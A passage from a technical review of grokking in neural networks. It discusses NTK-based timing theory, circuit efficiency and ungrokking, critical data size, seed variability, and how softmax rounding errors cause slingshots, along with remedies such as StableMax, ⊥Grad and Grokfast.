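Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, address the timing. In a homogeneous network trained with squared error, suppose the NTK stays fixed while the network fits its data. In a direction with NTK eigenvalue Λ, the share of the target that remains as error is then

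Lλ′ / (Λ + Lλ′)

where L is the power by which the output grows when all the weights grow, and λ′ is the weight decay adjusted for how the loss is averaged. If L = 2 and λ′ = 0.01, the network misses about 2% of the target in a direction with Λ = 1, but half of it where Λ = 0.02. The largest relative errors are therefore in the directions that the initial features represent worst.

According to the theory, these errors strengthen the NTK in the neglected directions that the task needs, while weight decay weakens it in every direction. The strengthening is slow, taking a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). Eventually the NTK becomes strong enough in the useful directions for the network to answer new questions correctly. The theory assumes that correcting an error in a useful direction also strengthens the NTK there, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

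Pracher and colleagues tested the timing on 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 small transformers learning addition modulo 23. Among those that grokked, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), even in the transformers, which are not homogeneous. They also fitted their formula to the boundary between settings that led to grokking and those that led only to memorization. The fit looks good but is weak evidence for the mechanism. The fitted values imply that the kernel's strength in the useful direction rose by only about 0.03% before the network generalized, and they had to multiply the predicted time by about 25. They say that these values are not measurements of the NTK.

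Their intervention is more convincing. They trained 40 pairs of two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, giving both members of each pair the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one member had an extra penalty that pulled its NTK towards that of an already trained network. After that, both trained in the same way. The networks with the early penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

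This is evidence that a better-aligned NTK can cause earlier generalization. However, matching the trained network's NTK may also have helped in other ways, because it contains information about how the answers relate to each other that an ordinary network would have to learn. A control with a shuffled version of the same NTK would show whether the alignment itself was responsible.

### Delays that feature learning does not explain

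Linear regression can grok with features that never change, so a network could also remain lazy throughout and still generalize late. The predicted timing doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because linear models with weight decay also have delays proportional to 1/(ηλ), as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to measure the features or intervene on them.

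Those measurements don't always agree. Mohamadi and colleagues report that both their two-layer networks and simple transformers leave the lazy regime only after fitting their training data. Kumar and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer with its linear approximation and found that the two diverged early, yet the transformer still grokked. They attribute the grokking to weight decay and conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. The two teams used different measures, which may account for some of the disagreement.

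A changing NTK is also a poor sign that generalization is near. Pracher and colleagues describe an image-classification study by Zheng and co-authors in which the NTK changed substantially before test performance improved. The improvement coincided more closely with changes in how the network arranged its internal representations. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime well before it learns useful features, and the rest of the delay depends on how long it takes to find them.

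## Does competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits explain the delay?

Competition between circuits only partly explains the delay, because the theory assumes that the generalizing circuit forms slowly. It is a good explanation of why a small network trained with weight decay ends up with a general rule instead of a lookup table, and it correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on arithmetic or invented facts, and nobody has yet separated the two circuits in an image classifier.

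### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 once it has grokked. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. To add a and b, it combines their angles using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of full turns that the angle makes as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The sum 60 + 80 gives the angle for 140. That is also the angle for 27, the correct answer, because the two differ by exactly k full turns.

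The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 steps make almost one full turn. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

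These five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of them from the output increased the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five waves reduced the loss by 70%. The network therefore depends on this method.

### Progress during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look back at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training set when they are missing, which stays low as long as the network can answer from memory. With 30% of the addition table as training data and a weight decay of 1, training went through three phases:

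- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was not yet using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss suddenly dropped, along with the sum of the squared weights.

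The network had therefore learned the general method before test accuracy jumped. Until the cleanup, its memorizing parts interfered with its answers to new questions, as leftover weights do in Gning and Dohmatob's simple model.

Steady progress during the plateau also counts against what Bertolotti and Cazzola call the "stumbling in the dark" hypothesis. On that view, a network that has fit its data wanders at random until it happens to reach a generalizing solution. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, Barak and co-authors ran experiments on sparse parity to look for the lucky starting points and training runs that random search should produce, and found none.

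Restricted and excluded loss can't forecast grokking, because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this limitation typical of such progress measures. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

### Why weight decay favours the general rule

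Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the change from one circuit to the other. Their theory has three conditions:

1. Both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can fit the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm.
3. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly.

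Larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss after a network has fit its training data, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights they require. The network can lower its total loss by strengthening the circuit that produces the same logits with smaller weights and weakening the other one.

To make this precise, let wᵢ be the strength of circuit i and Pᵢ its weight norm at strength 1. Varma and colleagues model the total loss as

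L(Σ wᵢ) + (λ/2) Σ (wᵢ^(1/κ) Pᵢ)²

where κ reflects how quickly a circuit's output grows when its weights grow. In a simple ReLU network, κ is the number of layers. If the circuits give the same logits on the training data, the training loss L depends only on their combined strength, so weight decay alone determines the best division between them. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes everything. When κ is below 2, every circuit survives, with a strength proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and memorizing took twice the norm, so the generalizing circuit is eight times as strong at the optimum.

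The simulation grokked when all three conditions held. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, it never took over. When the two circuits could grow equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

The delay therefore requires the third condition, but Varma and colleagues built it into the simulation through the starting values. They leave open why generalizing circuits form slowly in real networks. Tian's theory of feature learning suggests that they may do so because, after the network fits its data, the hidden layer learns only from the small error that weight decay leaves.

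### The critical data size

Efficiency also explains why grokking requires a minimum amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, whereas a general rule already covers it. Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing D examples takes a squared weight norm of mD, while the rule takes g for any D. Weight decay multiplies both costs by the same λ, so the rule is cheaper when

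λg < λmD, or D > g/m

The critical data size is then g/m. Because λ cancels, stronger weight decay should not change it. The argument holds as long as the penalty for memorizing rises with D, even if it is not actually proportional to D.

Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that memorizing and generalizing circuits need to produce a given logit on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. To isolate generalization, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method. As predicted, the required norm grew with dataset size for the memorizing networks and stayed constant for the generalizing ones. It also varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing circuits needed less norm than some generalizing ones.

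#### Ungrokking

If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset of the data below the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that the network would then lose its ability to generalize, and called this ungrokking. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when the subset was small enough, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The boundary in subset size was sharp and hardly depended on weight decay. They also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of these the boundary did not depend on weight decay either.

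This is the best evidence for the competition theory. The networks already had a general rule that fit every remaining example, so if the delay were only the time training takes to find the rule, we would not expect them to lose it.

#### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture and reach only middling test accuracy, an outcome called semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended this way. Others paused there before improving, including one trained on 1,532 examples that stayed at about 55% accuracy for 10 million epochs before reaching 100%. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

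The two experiments also gave different critical data sizes. Networks trained from scratch could end up at around 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while previously grokked networks fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000. A network may need more data to find a general rule than to keep it. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical data size is an oversimplification.

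#### Generalizing with help from another network

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report a more direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of an addition table modulo 107, and it did not generalize within 30,000 steps. They then trained a similar network on the same 20% to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. This second network generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking.

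The result shows that a network can learn the general rule without the pressure that Varma and colleagues' theory relies on. It is weaker evidence about the critical data size, because the first network's outputs carry information about modular addition that the 20% sample lacks. A longer run might also have generalized from the 20% sample, since Varma and colleagues' network eventually generalized from 1,532 examples, or 12% of a similar table.

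### Sparse and dense subnetworks

A network's total norm can fall while the norm of the part that generalizes grows. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports this for sparse parity. Each input had 40 bits, and the answer depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

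To find the part of the network that produced its answers, they removed as many neurons as possible without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. The network needed a large share of its neurons before grokking but only six or eight afterwards. The norm of those neurons began to grow rapidly just before test accuracy jumped, while the norms of most others decayed.

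Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three bits its own detector, and Merrill and colleagues also found a solution with six. They suspect that the networks use variants of these two designs. Training led to a compact solution but not the smallest possible one, since a four-neuron solution exists and none of their five runs found it.

Their results also show that the so-called memorizing circuit can contain a limited general rule. On modular addition, a transformer's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test questions that reversed a training question, such as 5 + 3 when the training set contained 3 + 5. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition. On division, where order does matter, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

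### Counting stored facts

Wang and colleagues applied the efficiency theory to their two-hop questions about invented facts. They used the number of facts each circuit has to store as a rough measure of its inefficiency.

Of the 40,000 single facts, only the 38,000 ordinary ones appear in two-hop training questions. Let φ be the number of these questions per ordinary fact. A memorizing circuit stores all 40,000 single facts and the answer to every two-hop question, or 40,000 + 38,000φ entries. The generalizing circuit stores each single fact at most twice, once for each lookup, so it needs at most 80,000 entries.

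| Two-hop questions per fact (φ) | Entries in the memorizing circuit | Entries in the generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 313,600 | At most 80,000 |
| 18 | 724,000 | At most 80,000 |

At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes about four times as many entries as generalizing, and the network generalized after a long delay. The delay disappeared at φ = 18, where memorizing takes nine times as many. Stronger weight decay also sped up generalization, as the theory predicts.

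The count can't explain why a network would need a minimum ratio, though. Each extra two-hop question adds one entry to the memorizing circuit and at most one to the upper layers of the generalizing circuit, so memorizing never takes fewer entries than generalizing. The count is also only a proxy for weight norm, which Wang and colleagues did not measure for either circuit.

### Is it the size of the dataset or its distribution?

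Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities while keeping the ratio φ at 9, to separate the effect of φ from that of the amount of data. The gap between the training and test curves hardly changed when measured in epochs, so they propose replacing the critical data size with a "critical data distribution".

This fits the efficiency theory better than it may seem to. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of facts that both circuits have to store, so their relative efficiency stays the same. In modular addition with a fixed modulus, more training data makes only the memorizing circuit less efficient. In both cases, the circuits' relative efficiency should be what matters. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio φ from that of the share of possible questions in the training set. Every entity had 20 facts, so a fixed φ always meant the same share.

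#### Rare subclasses

In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking mainly to a difference between the training and test distributions. They created four classes of points, each with two subclasses, and made some subclasses rare or absent in the training set. When those subclasses were absent, test accuracy plateaued. Including just 1% as many examples of them as of the other subclasses was enough for the model to generalize, though late. With such extreme imbalances, the delay appeared even in datasets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples.

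The results show that a weak signal from rare examples can take a long time to affect test accuracy. They are less convincing as a general explanation because every network started with weights eight times their default size, which can produce a delay by itself. Modular addition also groks when the training and test questions come from a random split of one table. Carvalho and colleagues would count chance differences in a small sample as a distribution shift, which makes their account similar to Levi and colleagues' analysis of linear regression.

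In a second dataset, where subclasses of the same class were close together, accuracy improved late even when some subclasses were missing. But in the version with rare subclasses, accuracy was already very high before the late rise, so it does not meet the second criterion. Carvalho and colleagues also describe a test on MNIST but give no detailed results.

#### Ordinary text

The boundary is less sharp for reviews than for arithmetic. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb film reviews with α = 10 and a weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until about step 350,000, then jumped to about 87%. This run meets all three criteria and is a clearer case than Liu and colleagues' LSTM, although it also required much larger starting weights than usual.

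The network still reached about 67% accuracy with less data than the proposed critical size, and about 80% with more. On Yelp reviews, cutting the dataset to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Varma and colleagues' theory may explain this. They say a sharp transition requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas a review classifier can use many partial rules based on single words.

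Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models needed more reviews to generalize, which the efficiency theory doesn't obviously predict. Because the experiments used enlarged starting weights, the larger models may also have had more excess weight to lose.

#### When more data slows learning

More data can also slow generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports this in small transformers trained to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two short strings of DNA letters. The networks reached high validation accuracy in the fewest steps with a medium-sized dataset. With three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

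On the largest alignment datasets, training and validation accuracy both took longer to rise but rose almost together, so this slowdown is not a longer grokking delay. In another test, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer, which the network could only memorize. Memorizing these bits took longer as the dataset grew, consistent with Varma and colleagues' assumption that memorizing becomes less efficient. However, the network began to generalize before it had finished memorizing, so memorization doesn't have to come first.

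A possible reason for the slowdown comes from simple cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. For one such rule, a small sample contains chance patterns that make the rule easier to find, and these fade as the sample grows. When So and colleagues added such patterns to the training data, the network generalized sooner on an unchanged validation set. The amount of data can therefore affect how fast a general rule forms, which Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't cover, as well as how efficient the rule is compared with memorizing.

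### Does the circuit or the weight norm set the timing?

Truong and colleagues suggest that circuit formation determines what a network learns, while the falling norm determines when it generalizes. They acknowledge that they did not intervene on the circuits, so their evidence shows only that the two happen at about the same time.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) provides more correlational evidence. It tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, and in all 14 with a clear delay, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize, but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner.

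An intervention on the representations provides contrary evidence. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training objective that favours representations with the task's true structure. In the best run, the network generalized 2.75 times sooner than it did without the objective, although many other runs stalled. The objective also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, which should have slowed grokking if the norm alone set the timing.

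In one control, an objective that favoured a consistent but wrong structure did not speed up generalization, so the benefit depended on the right structure. In another, 15 ordinary networks were forced to follow the same norms as the networks with the true structure, and none of them generalized. The norm therefore matters but does not control the timing alone, since helping the right representation to form can shorten the delay even at a norm that otherwise prevents generalization within the training budget.

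### Can researchers measure efficiency in advance?

A theory based on efficiency would be more useful if researchers could measure it without already knowing the circuit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, propose a measure of complexity that needs only the network and its training data. The idea is to find the smallest file that can describe the network without changing its training loss much:

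1. Round the weights, and replace the weight matrices with simpler ones of lower rank where this saves space.
2. Accept the simplified network only if its training loss differs from the original's by less than a tolerance, usually 1.
3. Compress it with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the file size.
4. Repeat with other amounts of simplification and keep the smallest file.

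DeMoss and colleagues tracked the complexity of networks trained on modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In regularized networks, complexity rose during memorization, then fell as the networks generalized. Without regularization, complexity generally stayed high and the networks never generalized. They conclude that complexity is the central quantity, and that having a small weight norm is only one way for a network to be simple.

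The result depends on how well the method compresses the network. With bzip2 alone, complexity looked almost flat. With rounding but no lower-rank matrices, networks trained with ordinary weight decay did not show the rise and fall in complexity on addition and subtraction. A network that seems complex may therefore have a simple structure that the method misses.

DeMoss and colleagues also connect complexity to a mathematical limit on test error:

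test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length of the shortest description of the network, n is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. For addition, n was about 2,550, so the network would have to fit into roughly 600 bytes for the limit to fall below 100%. None of the networks was close to that small, so the formula did not guarantee that any of them would generalize. Complexity also fell at the same time as test accuracy changed, so measuring it does not yet forecast generalization.

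Researchers could use Varma and colleagues' method to roughly predict whether a network will generalize. They could estimate the parameter norm needed to memorize from networks trained on random answers and the norm needed to generalize from networks trained on plentiful data, then find the dataset size at which the two are equal. But these norms vary between random seeds, and knowing that dataset size would not tell researchers how long a network needs to find the general rule.

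This would be harder to do for images. Researchers can shuffle the labels of handwritten digits to measure how efficiently a network memorizes them, but they have no equivalent of the trigonometric method for checking that a network uses only a general rule. Local complexity can be measured in image classifiers, but it describes how a network divides the space of images, not the efficiency of competing circuits. DeMoss and colleagues' compression method doesn't require a known circuit, so it could be a better starting point, although they tested it only on modular arithmetic.

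Varma and colleagues expect their theory to extend to such tasks, where large starting weights would make the generalizing circuit form slowly. Golechha's digit network is hard to explain with their theory, because it grokked while training rewarded large weights. If a generalizing circuit won the competition in that network, it needed some advantage other than a lower weight norm.

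## How much depends on the architecture, the optimizer and numerical precision?

Choosing a transformer over a simpler network changes the delay less than weight decay does, and sometimes less than the random seed does. The optimizer and numerical precision matter most when a classifier trains without weight decay. In that setting, rounding errors can stop a network from ever generalizing, and they also cause the spikes in training loss that one early theory linked to grokking. But rounding errors aren't the general cause of the delay, because networks still grok when researchers compute the loss precisely enough to avoid them.

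### Transformers and fully connected networks

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (March 2026) compares a one-layer transformer with a four-layer fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Both were trained on 20% of the possible pairs. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy. The table gives the average delay over five seeds, with the standard deviation.

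| Task (modulo 97) and weight decay | Fully connected network | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, customary values | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Addition, best value for each | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, best value for each | 24,800 ± 3,347 | 35,200 ± 17,470 | 1.42 |

None of the rows isolates the effect of the architecture. The paper describes the first row as a matched comparison, but the two networks were trained with different optimizers (gradient descent with momentum and AdamW) and different amounts of weight decay.

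The gap grows in the second row because tuning helped only the fully connected network. In a first round with three seeds, λ = 5 gave the transformer an average delay of 24,000 steps, the shortest of any value tried. With five seeds, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as at λ = 1. The transformer's delays also varied so much that the differences in the last two rows are only 1.3 to 1.4 times their standard errors. Five seeds are too few to show that the transformer is slower.

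Weight decay had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the fully connected network's delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, but raising it to 0.002 stopped the network from fitting its training data.

That sensitivity undermines the paper's claim that deeper networks need stabilizing features such as layer normalization and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In the relevant experiment, two-layer networks grokked in four of five runs, four-layer networks without these features in none, and eight-layer networks with them in three of five. But the four-layer networks never fit their training data. In the comparison above, four-layer networks that also lacked these features grokked in every run, with a quarter of the weight decay, twice the width and a higher learning rate.

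The activation function, which determines how a neuron responds to its input, is more likely to make a real difference. In the paper, networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, grokked about four times as fast as ReLU networks on both addition and multiplication. However, weight decay was tuned only for GELU, which may explain part of the advantage.

Bertolotti and Cazzola describe work in which Hu and co-authors modelled training as jumps between a few hidden states, inferred from statistics such as the norm and variance of the weights. Some runs took longer because they passed through "detour states" that delayed convergence. With layer normalization, batch normalization or skip connections, training could instead follow one direct sequence of states. But these features don't guarantee consistent timing. The transformer in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* had layer normalization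 and skip connections, yet its delays varied four to six times as much as those of the fully connected network, which had neither.

### How reliably does grokking recur?

A single run is weak evidence about any of these factors. The five two-layer networks in the depth experiment differed only in their random seed. Four of them had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized after 400,000.

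Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, measured how often transformers of three sizes generalize when they learn arithmetic on ten digits. The study used 12 seeds per setting, for 360 runs in total, and Ootani fixed the predictions before collecting the data. A run counted as a success if test accuracy was at least 70% in two consecutive checks within 15,000 epochs.

| Addition task | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
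|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.01 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Codes four swaps apart, λ = 0.1 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Codes eight swaps apart, λ = 0.1 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the last two rows, the same symbol can stand for one digit in the first position and another in the second, and the number of swaps measures how much the two codes differ. Larger networks performed worse when the codes conflicted, and the largest still failed with lower learning rates and three times as much training. The failures at λ = 0.01 are easier to explain, since weight decay is slow at that setting and may need more than 15,000 epochs.

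One prediction failed. Ootani had earlier found the highest success rate at intermediate weight decay, but in this study λ = 0.3 did as well as λ = 0.1 at every size. The success criterion doesn't require a delay, so the study is better evidence about how reliably networks generalize than about how late they do.

Ootani also reports from that earlier work that changing only the floating-point environment (how the hardware and software round numbers) reversed whether a run grokked for 16–19% of seeds. The overall success rates did not change significantly.

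### The slingshot mechanism

Rounding has a more systematic effect in long training runs without weight decay, but researchers first noticed the symptoms and attributed them to the optimizer. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When gradients become tiny, v shrinks too, so Adam can keep taking fairly large steps.

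Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, much as in the original division run. The network fit its training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, training went through a repeating cycle:

1. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly, while the network's features hardly change.
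2. The training loss suddenly spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong.
3. The norm levels off and the features change quickly. Validation accuracy often jumps at this point.

Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot and report that networks trained without explicit regularization almost never grokked unless slingshots occurred. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ eliminated the slingshots, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. Gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor grokking in 1.5 million steps.

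Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking in general. Kumar and colleagues' small networks grokked under plain gradient descent with squared error and no weight decay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, fully connected networks grokked under gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and cross-entropy. Thilak and colleagues themselves found that weight decay produced good generalization sooner and without clear slingshots.

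Their claim is more plausible for the narrower case of cross-entropy without regularization. In that case, plain gradient descent takes extremely small steps once a network has fit its data. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Lyu and co-authors that gradient descent would need around 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok, so its failure to grok after 1.5 million steps is weak evidence about slingshots. The experiment with ε has a similar problem, because a larger ε also limits how much Adam can amplify small gradients.

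### Softmax collapse

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to generalize without weight decay. The softmax function turns a classifier's logits, its scores zₖ for the possible answers, into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for three answers are 2, 1 and 0, and the first answer is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the probability to 0.99995 and lowers the loss to 0.00005, although the network still ranks the answers in the same order.

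Prieto and colleagues use the term "naïve loss minimization" for lowering the loss in this way without learning anything new. In many networks, the simplest way to do this is to enlarge the weights without changing their direction. Once their networks had fit the training data, the updates to the output layer pointed largely in the same direction as its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

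Eventually the logits become too far apart for the computer's arithmetic. Single precision, the usual number format in these experiments, stores about seven significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves it unchanged.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are then 1 and two copies of 0.0000000152, and the calculation continues as follows:

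| Quantity | Exact value | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

In softmax collapse, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, so the gradient for its logit, which is that probability minus 1, becomes exactly zero. The gradients for the other logits stay nonzero because the computer can store very small numbers accurately when it doesn't have to add them to 1.

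Prieto and colleagues tracked collapse in fully connected networks learning addition modulo 113 without regularization. Test accuracy stopped improving when a large share of the training examples had collapsed. This point came later when they computed the softmax in double precision and earlier in half precision. It also came earlier with less training data, which is easier to fit. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse set in before test accuracy had improved at all, so the network seemed unable to grok.

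Collapse may also explain the weak result on handwritten digits with cross-entropy, where the starting weights were 100 times their usual size. In Prieto and colleagues' version of that experiment, nearly all the examples had collapsed from the start, and the network improved only after weight decay had shrunk its weights.

### Two remedies

Prieto and colleagues' first remedy, StableMax, replaces exp(x) in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

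s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

In the example above, the logits 9, −9 and −9 become 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer has a probability of 0.98, and the gradient is far too large to round to zero. With StableMax, networks grokked on modular arithmetic and sparse parity without regularization, including when trained on 40% of the addition table. Their weight norm rose substantially during grokking.

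The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)] θ

The network can then no longer lower its loss just by enlarging its weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long period of overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also led to faster generalization than the best of several weight decay settings. (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* credits this method to Kumar and co-authors, and Bertolotti and Cazzola credit the analysis of collapse to Beck and co-authors, but both are Prieto and colleagues' work.)

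Networks that had failed to generalize did grok with StableMax, which is good evidence that rounding had been stopping them. They still generalized late, so rounding was not the only cause of the delay. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the scaling of the logits, since ⊥Grad removed it. However, a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so ⊥Grad also prevents most of the growth in the weights. Theories based on weight size or lazy training would also predict a shorter delay in that case.

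Neither StableMax nor ⊥Grad is a general improvement on standard training. In an image network trained on ImageNet, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, and ⊥Grad made little difference. With StableMax, a small language model's top five guesses included the correct token 51.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% with standard training.

### How rounding causes slingshots

Prieto and colleagues suspected that collapse also causes slingshots but did not show it. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that the spikes disappeared when they calculated the loss in double precision and kept the rest of the network in single precision.

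In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits add up to zero. After collapse they don't, because the one negative gradient is missing. Every training step then pushes the last layer's average weights away from the network's average features, and the features away from those weights. Both grow exponentially. Eventually some examples come close enough to the decision boundary for their missing gradients to reappear. By then Adam's running average v is tiny, so the optimizer takes a step about 40 times larger than before, and the loss spikes.

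Two interventions support this account. Subtracting the average from the logit gradients, so that they summed to zero again, prevented the spikes. In the second, Liu, Cao and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached zero. The spike came at about the same time, so it depends on the size of the steps rather than on Adam itself. But plain gradient descent never recovered from the spike.

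The architecture affects whether spikes occur. They appeared in all 20 runs with four image networks on CIFAR10, but not in a ResNet18. Batch normalization just before the last layer prevented them, while layer normalization in the same place made them appear sooner.

Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error by rewriting the formula. For a confident prediction, the standard calculation adds a tiny number to 1 and later subtracts 1 again. Their version keeps the tiny number separate throughout. The slingshots vanished, and generalization improved:

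- On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%, and networks grokked sooner.
- On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike cut the standard network's test accuracy from 61% to 23%. The corrected network continued smoothly to 85%.

Slingshots therefore do not reliably lead to generalization, but they may help a network that would otherwise be stuck. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' modular division runs, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. The original division run may have generalized in the same way, since it also had no weight decay. Researchers could test this by repeating that run with an accurate loss calculation.

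Rounding can't explain the delay in most of the other well-known experiments. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. computed their losses in double precision, as Barron et al. note, and their networks still grokked. Regression with squared error doesn't use a softmax, so rounding in the softmax can't cause the delay there.

Collapse does occur in language models, but with different effects. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable phrases such as "example.org". Computing the loss in double precision made the logits grow faster.

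### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, shortened the delay without relying on any theory of circuits, features or rounding. Gradients fluctuate from step to step because each step uses a different sample of the training data. Lee and colleagues proposed that the fast fluctuations lead to overfitting and the slow changes lead to generalization. They therefore added a multiple of the recent average to each gradient:

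ĝₜ = gₜ + a × (average of the last w gradients)

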